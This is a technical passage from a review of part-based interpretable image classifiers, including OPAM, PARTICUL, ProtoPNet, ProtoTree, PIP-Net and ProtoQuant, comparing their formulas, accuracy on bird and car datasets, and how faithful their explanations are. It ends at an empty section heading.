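| Head, and a wing tip with some fence | 3,200 | 0 | 800 | 0.5 | 1,200 |

The head and body pair scores highest, even though the two head patches have the highest map values. The formula also favours large patches. Two patches of 20 by 20 pixels placed exactly on the eye stripe and the throat could score at most 800. OPAM is therefore unlikely to select the small markings that a birder would use to tell two sparrows apart.

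Unlike Part-based R-CNN, OPAM has no record of where heads usually are, and the patches it selects are in no particular order. To align them across images, it groups the channels in a late layer of its classifier into two clusters by the similarity of their weights. It then resizes each patch, runs it through the network, adds up the responses in each cluster, and assigns the patch to the cluster with the larger total. Peng and colleagues judged from examples that on birds, cars and pets, one cluster collects heads and the other bodies. On flowers, the parts vary from petals and buds to single blooms in a bunch.

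### What the parts add to OPAM

OPAM makes its final decision with three networks, one for the whole photograph, one for the object and one for the selected parts. It takes a weighted sum of the probabilities they give to each class, with weights chosen by cross-validation on the training images. For CUB the weights were 0.4 for the photograph, 0.4 for the object and 0.2 for the parts, so the parts contribute at most 0.2 to a class's score, which has a maximum of 1.

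OPAM reached 85.83% accuracy on CUB and 92.19% on Stanford Cars, a set of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. It was the most accurate on CUB of the methods that Peng and colleagues compared, including those that used part labels. One competitor reached 85.40% with the older AlexNet and the true part positions at test time, so the ranking doesn't show that discovered parts are better than labelled ones.

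| What OPAM's classifier uses | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 80.82% |
| Object | 83.74% |
| Parts | 80.65% |
| Photograph and object | 84.79% |
| Photograph and parts | 84.41% |
| Object and parts | 84.73% |
| All three | 85.83% |

Classifying from the parts alone was almost as accurate as classifying from the whole photograph, but adding the parts to the photograph and the object raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured the same gain in *Unsupervised Part Mining for Fine-grained Image Classification*. Their system, UPM, finds parts without even class labels, by looking for places in an image where many channels respond at once. With a ResNet-50 backbone, its accuracy on CUB rose from 84.4% to 85.4% when the parts were added to the photograph and object.

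Peng and colleagues also tested the steps of part selection by classifying with the parts alone. Accuracy was 65.41% with patches chosen by channel clusters, as in the earlier system, and 79.74% with patches chosen by the two spatial constraints. Aligning the latter patches, which identifies a patch as "the head" rather than just a useful patch, added less than one point, raising accuracy to 80.65%.

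The OPAM paper measures only accuracy. It doesn't use CUB's marked points to check how often the "head" patch contained the beak, or how often the alignment put a head in the body cluster. The evidence that OPAM finds heads and bodies consists of example images.

### PARTICUL trains the detectors directly

OPAM and UPM select parts one image at a time and must then group the patches that belong together. *PARTICUL* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2022) avoids the second step by training a fixed set of detectors on all the images at once. Each detector is applied to every image, so the patches it selects are already grouped.

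PARTICUL starts from a frozen VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, that turns an image $x$ into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors $F(x)$. A detector is a single vector of weights $k_i$, as long as the vectors in the grid. Multiplying it with the vector at each location gives one score per location. A softmax then makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one, which produces the part map:

$$P_i(x) = \text{softmax}\big(F(x) * k_i\big)$$

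Each detector is therefore a weighted combination of all the channels, which is consistent with the population-encoding results. VGG-19 has 512 channels in its last layers, so six detectors have only 3,072 learned weights.

Two objectives shape these numbers. The locality objective rewards a detector for concentrating its map in one place. Let $G_i(x)_{h,w}$ be the sum of the part map over the 3 by 3 block of locations centred on row $h$ and column $w$. With $p$ detectors and $n$ training images, the objective is

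$$\mathcal{L}_{loc} = -\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{h,w}\, G_i(x)_{h,w}$$

It reaches its minimum of −1 when every map lies entirely within one block. Using a block rather than a single location lets a part spread over neighbouring vectors. The unicity objective discourages detectors from choosing the same location:

$$\mathcal{L}_{uni} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max\Big(0,\; \max_{h,w}\sum_{i=1}^{p}P_i(x)_{h,w} - 1\Big)$$

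Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{loc} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{uni}$, with $\lambda = 0.2$.

For example, suppose two detectors each put 0.9 of their map on the same location on the head and the rest right beside it. The locality term is −1. The maps add up to 1.8 at the shared location, 0.8 over the limit, so the total is −1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.84. If one detector moves to the tail, the penalty disappears. The move lowers the total even if the tail is harder to localize, as long as more than 0.68 of that detector's map falls within one block.

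Without the penalty, every detector trained on CUB converged on the bird's head. Adding it gave six detectors a score of 0.87 on a measure of how little their maps overlap, where 1 means no overlap and 1/6 means that all six maps are the same. Because the penalty applies to locations rather than body parts, two detectors can still both find the head if they select neighbouring vectors. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed several detectors around the head in their examples.

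The formulas also do not require a detector to find the same body part in every image. A detector with large enough weights will produce a sharp peak somewhere in any photograph. In the example images, however, the peaks tend to recur on the same parts, such as the legs, and a person can then name the detector.

Training the detectors requires no class labels, and training the backbone on the species first improved them only slightly. The method still depends on labels in two ways. The backbone learned from the ImageNet classes, of which Xiao and colleagues counted 59 that are birds. Someone also has to supply a collection in which every image shows the same broad kind of object, because otherwise few patterns will recur in all the images.

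### Telling when a part is hidden

Because a softmax always sums to one, a leg detector produces a part map of full strength even when the bird is sitting on its legs. PARTICUL's confidence measure uses the scores from before the softmax to deal with this. For each detector it takes the highest score in the image, $H_i(x)$, and fits a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to the values of $H_i$ over the training images. The confidence is the share of the curve that lies below the new image's score:

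$$C_i(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{H_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If leg scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image that scores 6 gets a confidence of about 2%.

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the measure on a leg detector, using 2,080 CUB photographs in which the leg colour is annotated as not visible. The highest scores in these photographs were clearly lower overall than in the training set. In some of them the detector was confident and the legs turned out to be visible, so the measure can also help find annotation mistakes.

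The test covered one detector, and the paper reports no error rates. Its examples ignore a part when its confidence is below 2%. If the bell curve fits well, only about 2% of training photographs can fall below that threshold, but the 2,080 photographs annotated as having hidden legs make up about 18% of CUB. Unless most of those annotations are wrong, a 2% threshold would miss most cases of hidden legs.

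A follow-up paper, *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023), used the same measure to recognise images unlike those in the training set. It averaged the confidence of all the detectors and replaced the bell curve with a similar one that is faster to compute. With six detectors trained on CUB, a random bird photograph received a higher confidence than a random car photograph 99.1% of the time. For detectors trained on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 very different kinds of object, the figure against the same cars was 41.0%, which is worse than guessing. Caltech-101 also contains some cars, which makes the comparison harder.

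They also blurred the CUB photographs. Average confidence should have fallen as the blur increased. It did with a version of VGG-19, but it rose with a ResNet-50 backbone. Low confidence can therefore mean that a part is hidden, but how far to trust it depends on the backbone.

### A score that is a sum over parts

For classification, PARTICUL computes a part vector for each detector, and a separate small network turns that vector into a score for every class. The score of class $c$ is

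$$s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{p} g_{i,c}(v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of part $i$ and $g_{i,c}$ is the score its network gives to the class. Each term is that part's evidence, and unlike in OPAM, nothing else enters the sum.

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared this classifier with opaque models and with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two systems that classify by comparing image regions with learned prototypes.

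| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 on the whole image | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| OPAM | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| OPAM, parts only | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| PARTICUL, 2 parts | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| PARTICUL, 6 parts | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| PARTICUL, 10 parts | 82.3% | 88.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% |

With ten parts, PARTICUL was one percentage point less accurate on CUB and 0.7 points less accurate on cars than an opaque network of the same type. It beat ProtoPNet, even though ProtoPNet used object boxes in training, and roughly matched ProtoTree on CUB, although ProtoTree used the stronger ResNet-50. The best opaque system in the comparison, which combined parts with features of the whole image, reached 87.3% on CUB and 93.3% on cars. Explaining the whole score by parts therefore lowered accuracy only slightly compared with a plain network, but by about five points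 compared with the best opaque system.

In 80% of the CUB photographs that only the plain network classified correctly, at least one of PARTICUL's part networks predicted the right species, but the others outvoted it. Each part's vote counts even when the part, such as the legs, is hidden in the photograph. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest weighting each part's vote by its confidence, but they left that for future work.

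### What a reader can see in each

Peng and colleagues built OPAM for accuracy. To see why it called a bird a song sparrow, a user can look at the object box, the part patches and the probabilities from the three networks. Those probabilities may show that the parts scored higher for another species but were outweighed. They don't show which difference between two species mattered. Zhang, Wei and colleagues had made some progress on this in *Weakly Supervised Fine-Grained Image Categorization* (2015), using only class labels. When they compared two species of vireo, their method picked out the black cap of one and the yellow throat of the other.

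PARTICUL offers more to inspect. Each detector gives the reader a highlighted region, a confidence and an amount of evidence for each species, and the amounts for a species add up to its final score. If the leg detector added four points to the wrong species at a confidence of 1%, the reader has found the likely mistake. The highlighted region needs some care, because Xu-Darme and colleagues draw it with SmoothGrad, a post-hoc heatmap method, instead of displaying the part map. As in Part-based R-CNN, the explanation also doesn't show why a part received its score. For example, two layers of 4,096 units each separate the head's vector from the head's score. Xu-Darme and colleagues accept that prototypes are more transparent in this respect.

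The two systems also differ in how much of the evidence attributed to a part comes from that part. OPAM crops its patches before classifying them, which limits leakage as in Part-based R-CNN, but the parts get only a fifth of the weight in its classification. PARTICUL classifies from the parts alone, but takes their vectors from a feature map of the whole photograph. Even VGG-16, which is shallower than PARTICUL's VGG-19, has a receptive field nearly half as wide as a 448-pixel photograph, so a vector on the bird's head can also depend on the wing and sometimes the tail.

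Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that other researchers judge similar detectors only by classification accuracy. Apart from the leg test, they judged their own the same way. They didn't compare their part maps with CUB's marked points, although NMI and ARI were already available for this. They could also have easily checked whether PARTICUL's "head" evidence is really about the head by covering the rest of the bird and seeing whether the head's score changed, but they didn't report such a test. Neither they nor Peng and colleagues asked people to use the explanations. The 2023 survey that counts discovered parts as concepts cites both OPAM and PARTICUL.

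## ProtoPNet: parts learned separately for each class

Unlike PARTICUL's explanations, ProtoPNet's show why a region received its score. ProtoPNet scores a region by how closely it resembles a patch of a training photograph, and it shows the two patches side by side. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) likens this to a radiologist comparing a suspected tumour with typical ones.

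ProtoPNet learns from class labels, without part labels. For their main results on CUB, however, Chen and colleagues cropped every photograph to the bird using the dataset's bounding boxes.

### Comparing a photograph with stored patches

A convolutional network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. ProtoPNet compares each of these 49 vectors with its prototypes, which are learned reference vectors of the same length. Every class has ten prototypes of its own, so a model for CUB's 200 species has 2,000. The similarity between photograph $x$ and prototype $p_j$ is

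$$g_j(x) = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite. The closer a vector lies to the prototype, the higher the value. Only the best match in the photograph counts, wherever it is.

The score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the similarities, $s_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, g_j(x)$. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes. A later step pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on evidence of the form "this is a song sparrow because it doesn't look like a Savannah sparrow".

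Here is one decision with three prototypes and invented numbers. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, and the negative weights have reached zero. (A real model would have ten prototypes for each species.)

| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest vector | Similarity | Added to Savannah sparrow | Added to song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah sparrow, head | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
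| Savannah sparrow, tail | 0.50 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Song sparrow, breast | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The model classifies the bird as a Savannah sparrow, mostly because of the head. A user sees a box around the head in the new photograph, the training patch it resembles, and the 4.6 points of part evidence. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for similarity to a head prototype and 4.4 for similarity to a wing prototype.

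### How training shapes the prototypes

Training starts by adjusting the network and the prototypes together, with the weights $w$ fixed. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, it minimises two terms over the $n$ training photographs:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j \in \text{own class}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j \notin \text{own class}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$$

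The cluster term (Clst) is low when every photograph has at least one vector close to a prototype of its own class. The separation term (Sep) is low when all of each photograph's vectors are far from the prototypes of other classes. If the sparrow in the example were a training image, it would contribute 0.01 to the cluster sum and −0.05 to the separation sum. Training would pull its head vector closer to the head prototype and push its breast vector away from the song sparrow's breast prototype. Neither term would affect the tail prototype, because another prototype of the same class is already closer.

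The next step is projection. ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from any training photograph of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j}\lVert z - p_j\rVert$$

where $Z_j$ contains all those vectors. From then on, the prototype is the vector of a real place in a real photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change any correct answer that the model had given by a wide enough margin. Training then readjusts the weights $w$ with everything else fixed, and the whole cycle can repeat.

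Projection replaces each prototype with the vector of a training patch, so the patch shown to the user corresponds to a vector the model uses in its calculation. Most criticism of ProtoPNet concerns the gap between the pixels the user sees and the vectors the model compares.

### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers that used the same backbones and the same cropped photographs.

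| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it with both VGG networks. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets, with 6,000 prototypes in total, gave 84.8%. Cropping the photographs to the boxes helped a good deal. On uncropped photographs, three single models reached only 72.7% to 75.7%, and 80.8% when combined.

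### Why a prototype is not yet a part

The table above labels one prototype "head", but training does not force it to match the head in every photograph. The cluster term is satisfied if at least one vector in the photograph is close to at least one prototype of the right class, so the prototype that matched the head in one photograph can match the breast in the next.

Several prototypes can also match the same region of an image. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, show a ProtoPNet explanation in which three of the four most active prototypes overlap near the bird's wing, while none cover the legs or tail. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) calls this prototype collapse. Without constraints, prototypes drift towards the one region that best separates the classes, and penalties added to the training objective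 don't reliably prevent this.

The separation term makes it even harder to learn anatomy that species share. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, give the example of a chipping sparrow's wing prototype, which has to match chipping sparrows' wings but not the almost identical wings of field sparrows. ProtoPNet has separate prototypes for each species, with nothing in the model to connect them, and no general wing detector.

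The number of prototypes is also a problem. All 2,000 play some part in the comparison, and hardly anyone will look through that many to find out what a model has learned.

### Fewer prototypes, shared between classes

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes as a decision tree and looks for one prototype anywhere in the photograph at each branching point. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) shows a scarlet tanager that the tree identifies by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. No prototype belongs to a single class, and the one at the top of the tree helps to sort all 200 species.

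During training, a photograph follows both branches at every split. The share that takes the "present" branch is $\exp(-\lVert z^* - p\rVert)$, where $z^*$ is the vector nearest to prototype $p$. At a distance of 0.1, about 90% goes to "present" and 10% to "absent". Each end point, or leaf, holds a learned probability for every class. The prediction is the average of the leaves' probabilities, weighted by the share of the photograph that reached each leaf.

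A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes. Many of its leaves favour no particular class, and removing them reduces the number of prototypes to about 202 without lowering accuracy. After training, the tree can also classify a photograph by following only the most probable path. This gave the same answer as the weighted average for 99.9% of test photographs and took 8.3 decisions on average.

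ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but ProtoTree used a stronger backbone, pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. When Huang and colleagues trained both with the same ResNet-34, ProtoTree reached 70.1% and ProtoPNet 79.2%.

A small tree is easy to read, so odd reasoning in it is easier to spot. One of the trees separates grey catbirds from black terns by whether the image contains a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water behind them. Nauta and colleagues see the exposure of such biases as an advantage of the tree. They also found that prototypes near the top are sometimes hard to interpret, probably because a single patch has to divide a large group of species in two.

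PIP-Net (2023), a later system by Nauta, Seifert and two co-authors, keeps the sum of evidence and shares the prototypes. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, it has no separate layer of prototypes. Each channel of the backbone's last feature map serves as one. At every location, a softmax makes the channels compete, so that a location belongs mostly to a single prototype. PIP-Net then takes each prototype's highest value in the photograph, $s_k(x)$, and computes

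$$s_c = \sum_{k} w_{c,k}\, s_k(x), \qquad w_{c,k} \ge 0$$

With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, there are 768 prototypes in total across all classes, according to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025). Each class uses only a few prototypes because training drives most of the weights to zero, and a prototype can only count in favour of a class.

PIP-Net is also designed to make each prototype mean the same thing everywhere. Before it learns the classes, it learns to assign matching locations in two altered copies of a photograph to the same prototype. *Birds look like cars* (2025) gives PIP-Net's full objective as a weighted sum of a term for this alignment, a term that keeps many prototypes in use, and the classification error.

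PIP-Net drops ProtoPNet's projection step. Its prototypes are directions in feature space, and a user learns what each one means by looking at the image patches that activate it most. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often find PIP-Net parts with no clear meaning.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for purity, which measures how consistently a prototype's patches contain the same annotated body part. On CUB, PIP-Net scored 0.93, ProtoPNet 0.46 and ProtoTree 0.14. Much of PIP-Net's lead depends on its finer grid of 28 by 28 locations and on retraining the backbone. With a 7 by 7 grid and most of the backbone frozen, its purity fell to 0.34.

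### Similar vectors, different-looking patches

ProtoPNet's explanations take the form "this looks like that", but the model only measures how close two vectors are. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people, and whether the reverse holds.

For the first test, they took birds that the model classified correctly and prototypes that it had matched to a sensible place. They then searched for small pixel changes, at most 8/255 of the brightness range, that would move the match to an obviously wrong place. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's head in the original photo. After a change too small for a person to see, it matched the stomach even more strongly. The predicted species stayed correct throughout, so checking the prediction would not have revealed that the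 explanation was wrong.

For the other test, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. The model then matched its prototypes closely to compressed test photographs of those species. The similarities dropped sharply when the model received the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to a person. The model had learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanations pointed to heads and wings.

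The altered pixels came from a deliberate search, and neural networks in general are vulnerable to such attacks. The compression result matters more in practice, because a dataset can easily combine images from different sources. An odd match is also much harder to spot on a medical scan than on a bird.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on attacked or altered images makes the matches more robust but lowers accuracy. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses the problem differently by reporting which property of the patch, such as its colour or shape, produced the match in already trained ProtoPNets. LucidPPN (2024) is designed to process colour separately from shape and texture. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, it reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net and 88.4% for an ordinary classifier.

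### Boxes that leave out the cause

Even if the similarity is real, the box can mark the wrong region as its source, because leakage lets pixels outside the box affect the vector.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype's activation depends on pixels outside the box shown to users. For every CUB test photograph, they took the most active prototype and drew its box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's activation. If the activation came only from the box, these changes would have no effect.

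The table shows how far the box moves (one minus the overlap of the old and new boxes), how much of the activation is lost, and how many prototypes of other classes come to rank above the original one. It also includes TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet with a different similarity measure.

| System | Box movement | Activation lost | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
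| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |

ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its strongest activation through changes to pixels that its explanation presents as irrelevant. With VGG-16, whose receptive field is narrower, it lost 7.0%. (ProtoTree was also more accurate than ProtoPNet in these runs, unlike in those of Huang and colleagues, so the ranking of the two seems to depend on how they are trained.)

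The retrained versions use one or both of two remedies. The first covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. The second runs each photograph through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This extra pass lengthens training by about 40%. Together, the two remedies nearly closed the gap for ProtoPNet without lowering its accuracy on normal photographs, but they barely helped ProtoPool, another variant, whose box still moved by 30%.

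A good result here means that one kind of attack failed, but some leakage may remain. Isolation, which IsoPartFormer uses, would rule out leakage by computing a part's features from that part's pixels alone.

### Scoring prototypes against marked body points

Researchers had mostly defended prototypes by showing a few well-chosen pictures or asking people to judge them. Huang and colleagues wanted scores that anyone could recompute from CUB's 15 labelled part locations.

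The consistency and stability scores both depend on which marked points fall inside a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the place where a prototype is most active. The consistency score is the share of prototypes for which the same point falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of the prototype's class. A Savannah sparrow prototype is consistent if its box contains the beak in nine photographs out of ten, but not if it contains the beak in seven and no other point more often. The stability score measures how often the box still contains exactly the same points after random noise is added to each photograph.

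| System, with ResNet-34 | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Across five backbones, between 15% and 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, so most did not match a fixed body part even within their own species. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a box of that size covers about a third of the width of a 224-pixel photograph and can easily contain a whole head. ProtoTree's low score shows that reducing the number of prototypes doesn't by itself make them consistent.

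Huang and colleagues' own model is a modified ProtoPNet. It computes each class score only from that class's prototypes, so training pushes a wing prototype less strongly to ignore similar wings on other species. An additional training term encourages locations in the deep feature map to be as similar to each other as they are in an earlier map, where each vector still describes a small neighbourhood.

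Prototypes can score well on consistency without being built into the classifier. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracts them from an ordinary classifier after training, and its consistency scores were about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than those of earlier systems on four backbones. *OPAL* (2026) points out that this extraction leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. Consistency therefore measures where a prototype lands in an image, not whether that patch influenced the classifier's decision.

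The consistency and stability scores both miss some flaws. All ten prototypes of a species can be consistent even if they all mark the head. The stability score counts a box as a match if it contains no marked point both before and after noise is added, so a prototype that always marks background, such as a fence, gets a perfect score.

### Prototypes on vision transformers

Newer systems replace the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProtoViT, in which a prototype is a small group of patches rather than a single patch. The patches can shift relative to each other to fit a bird in a different pose, and the number of patches varies between prototypes. ProtoViT reached 85.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 86.9% for the same transformer used as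 an ordinary classifier. In the test with altered surroundings, its activation fell by 2.9%, but its box still moved by 21.7%.

To reduce the overlap between prototypes, Zhu and colleagues replaced direct training of the prototypes with clustering, using features from DINO or its successor DINOv2. For each species, their method removes the background and assigns every remaining patch vector to one of a few clusters. It chooses the assignment that makes the vectors most similar to their cluster's prototype while keeping the clusters about the same size. Each prototype is a running average of the vectors in its cluster. The method then freezes the prototypes and adds a trainable block to the transformer to separate the species better. Both stages use class labels but no part labels.

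The equal sizes keep the clusters from all gathering in one place. Without the constraints on assignment, accuracy was 9%. But equal sizes are artificial, because a bird's beak covers far fewer patches than its body.

To measure overlap, Zhu and colleagues draw a box around each prototype's strongest activation and subtract the average overlap between the boxes of a class from 1. They call the result distinctiveness. These are their results on CUB with DINOv2 and five prototypes per species:

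| System | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3% | 63.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 67.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 90.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 66.4% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

In the first row, ProtoPNet classified 88% of the birds correctly, although almost none of its prototypes consistently matched the same body part. Huang and colleagues had found that accuracy and consistency generally rise together, but a strong backbone can evidently produce high accuracy without consistency. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, this ProtoPNet's most active regions lie mostly in the background. Leakage is a likely reason, since the vector of a patch of sky can contain enough information about the bird to identify it.

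Clustering gives each of the 200 species its own set of well-separated regions, with five prototypes per species. But nothing links the head cluster of one sparrow species to that of another.

ProtoQuant, from 2026, shares its prototypes across classes and keeps the backbone frozen. It first learns a codebook, a list of reference vectors, without using class labels. It assigns each feature vector to the entry with the most similar direction, and moves each entry towards the vectors assigned to it. Janusz and colleagues then train a classifier on the class labels. Like PIP-Net's, it has competition between entries at each location and no negative weights.

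ProtoQuant also works on images far more varied than birds. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it reached 77.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50, three points below the ordinary classifier. InfoDisent, an earlier prototype system, reached 67.8%. On the CUB bird dataset, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, less than a point below the ordinary classifier.

ProtoQuant's activations are also hard to disturb. When Janusz and colleagues repeated the test with altered surroundings on a vision transformer, its activation fell by 0.07% and its accuracy by 0.35 percentage points. The box still moved by 20%, which they attribute to inaccurate methods for drawing it. A user who sees the box therefore can't rely on it much more than on ProtoViT's.

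A stable entry need not represent a body part either. ProtoQuant's purity on CUB was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's. Its explanations are also not short by default. When only the ten most important entries per species were kept, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and further training brought it back to 86.1%. As a rule of thumb, Janusz and colleagues use ten times as many codebook entries as classes, or 2,000 for CUB, the same number as ProtoPNet had.

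## PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer: one set of parts shared by all classes

PDiscoNet and its successor PDiscoFormer use one short list of parts, usually between 4 and 50, for all classes, whereas ProtoPNet and ProtoQuant use 2,000 reference vectors for CUB. The same head detector has to work on all 200 bird species in CUB, so a person can name it once and then check it in any photograph. PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer learn from class labels, without part labels.

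Training on class labels alone isn't enough to produce a set of distinct parts shared by all classes. A network could classify birds well with one part map that covers the whole bird and 15 that cover nothing. PDiscoNet therefore adds training penalties based on assumptions about what parts are like. Many of these assumptions come from two earlier systems, SCOPS and region grouping.

### SCOPS: assumptions in place of labels

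*SCOPS* (Hung, Jampani and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to divide one kind of object, such as birds or faces, into parts. It uses no class labels for these images, but it relies on features from a VGG-19 trained with ImageNet's labels. The network produces $K$ part maps and a background map, and a softmax makes them sum to one at every pixel.

The first assumption is that a part is compact. Let $R_k(u)$ be the value of part map $k$ at pixel $u$, $z_k$ the sum of that map, and $c_k$ its centre. The concentration penalty is the spread of each map around its centre:

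$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \sum_k \sum_u \lVert u - c_k\rVert^2\,\frac{R_k(u)}{z_k}$$

The network divides a photograph and a rotated, shifted or resized copy of it into parts. The equivariance penalty penalizes the network when the part maps don't move with the picture.

Neither penalty stops part 3 from being the beak in one photograph and the tail in the next. For that, SCOPS has a reference vector $w_k$ for each part, shared by all photographs, and tries to rebuild VGG-19's feature vectors $V(u)$ from these references:

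$$\mathcal{L}_{sc} = \sum_u \Big\lVert V(u) - \sum_k R_k(u)\,w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The error is small only if the pixels of part 3 have similar features in every photograph. Two further constraints keep the reference vectors different from each other and suppress features outside the most eye-catching region, which usually contains the object.

On CelebA with eight parts, SCOPS had a keypoint error of 15.0%. The error rose to 28.5% without the reference vectors, 22.1% without the background constraint, 21.9% without concentration and 18.6% without equivariance. SCOPS also has a weakness that these figures don't measure, because it is designed as if every part appears in every image. This isn't true of a photograph of a bird sitting on its legs, or of almost any photograph in a dataset that mixes snakes with cars.

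### Region grouping: how often should a part appear?

*Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (Huang and Li, 2020) combined part discovery with classification. Its network compares every vector in the feature map with a small dictionary of part vectors and pools the features assigned to each part. An attention module then sets the weight of each part in the classification. Training uses class labels.

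Huang and Li's main assumption is that a part is either clearly present or clearly absent in any one photograph, so its strength across many photographs should cluster near 0 and near 1, in the shape of a U. The designer chooses the height of each end, which sets how often the part is expected to appear. For birds and faces, Huang and Li put almost all the weight on "present". For iNaturalist, whose 5,089 species range from plants to mammals, their setting means that each part should appear in about two-thirds of the photographs.

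To apply this, the network takes a part's highest value in each photograph of a training batch, sorts these values, and compares them with the sorted values that the assumed distribution would give. In a batch of six with the two-thirds setting, the targets are roughly 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so a part with a highest value of 0.5 in all six photographs incurs a penalty.

Removing this penalty on CelebA made the parts much worse, raising the keypoint error from 8.4% to 12.3%, but accuracy at recognising facial attributes fell only from 91.5% to 91.3%. On CUB, the full system reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary ResNet-101.

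Huang and Li found many failures on iNaturalist and suspected that one distribution could not describe all parts of 5,089 species. Van der Klis and colleagues later saw a similar problem with region grouping on CUB and PartImageNet. In their CUB examples, the model used only two or three of its 16 parts for the decision and spread the rest over the background. On PartImageNet, one of its eight parts covered the whole object.

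### Finding parts by reconstruction or clustering

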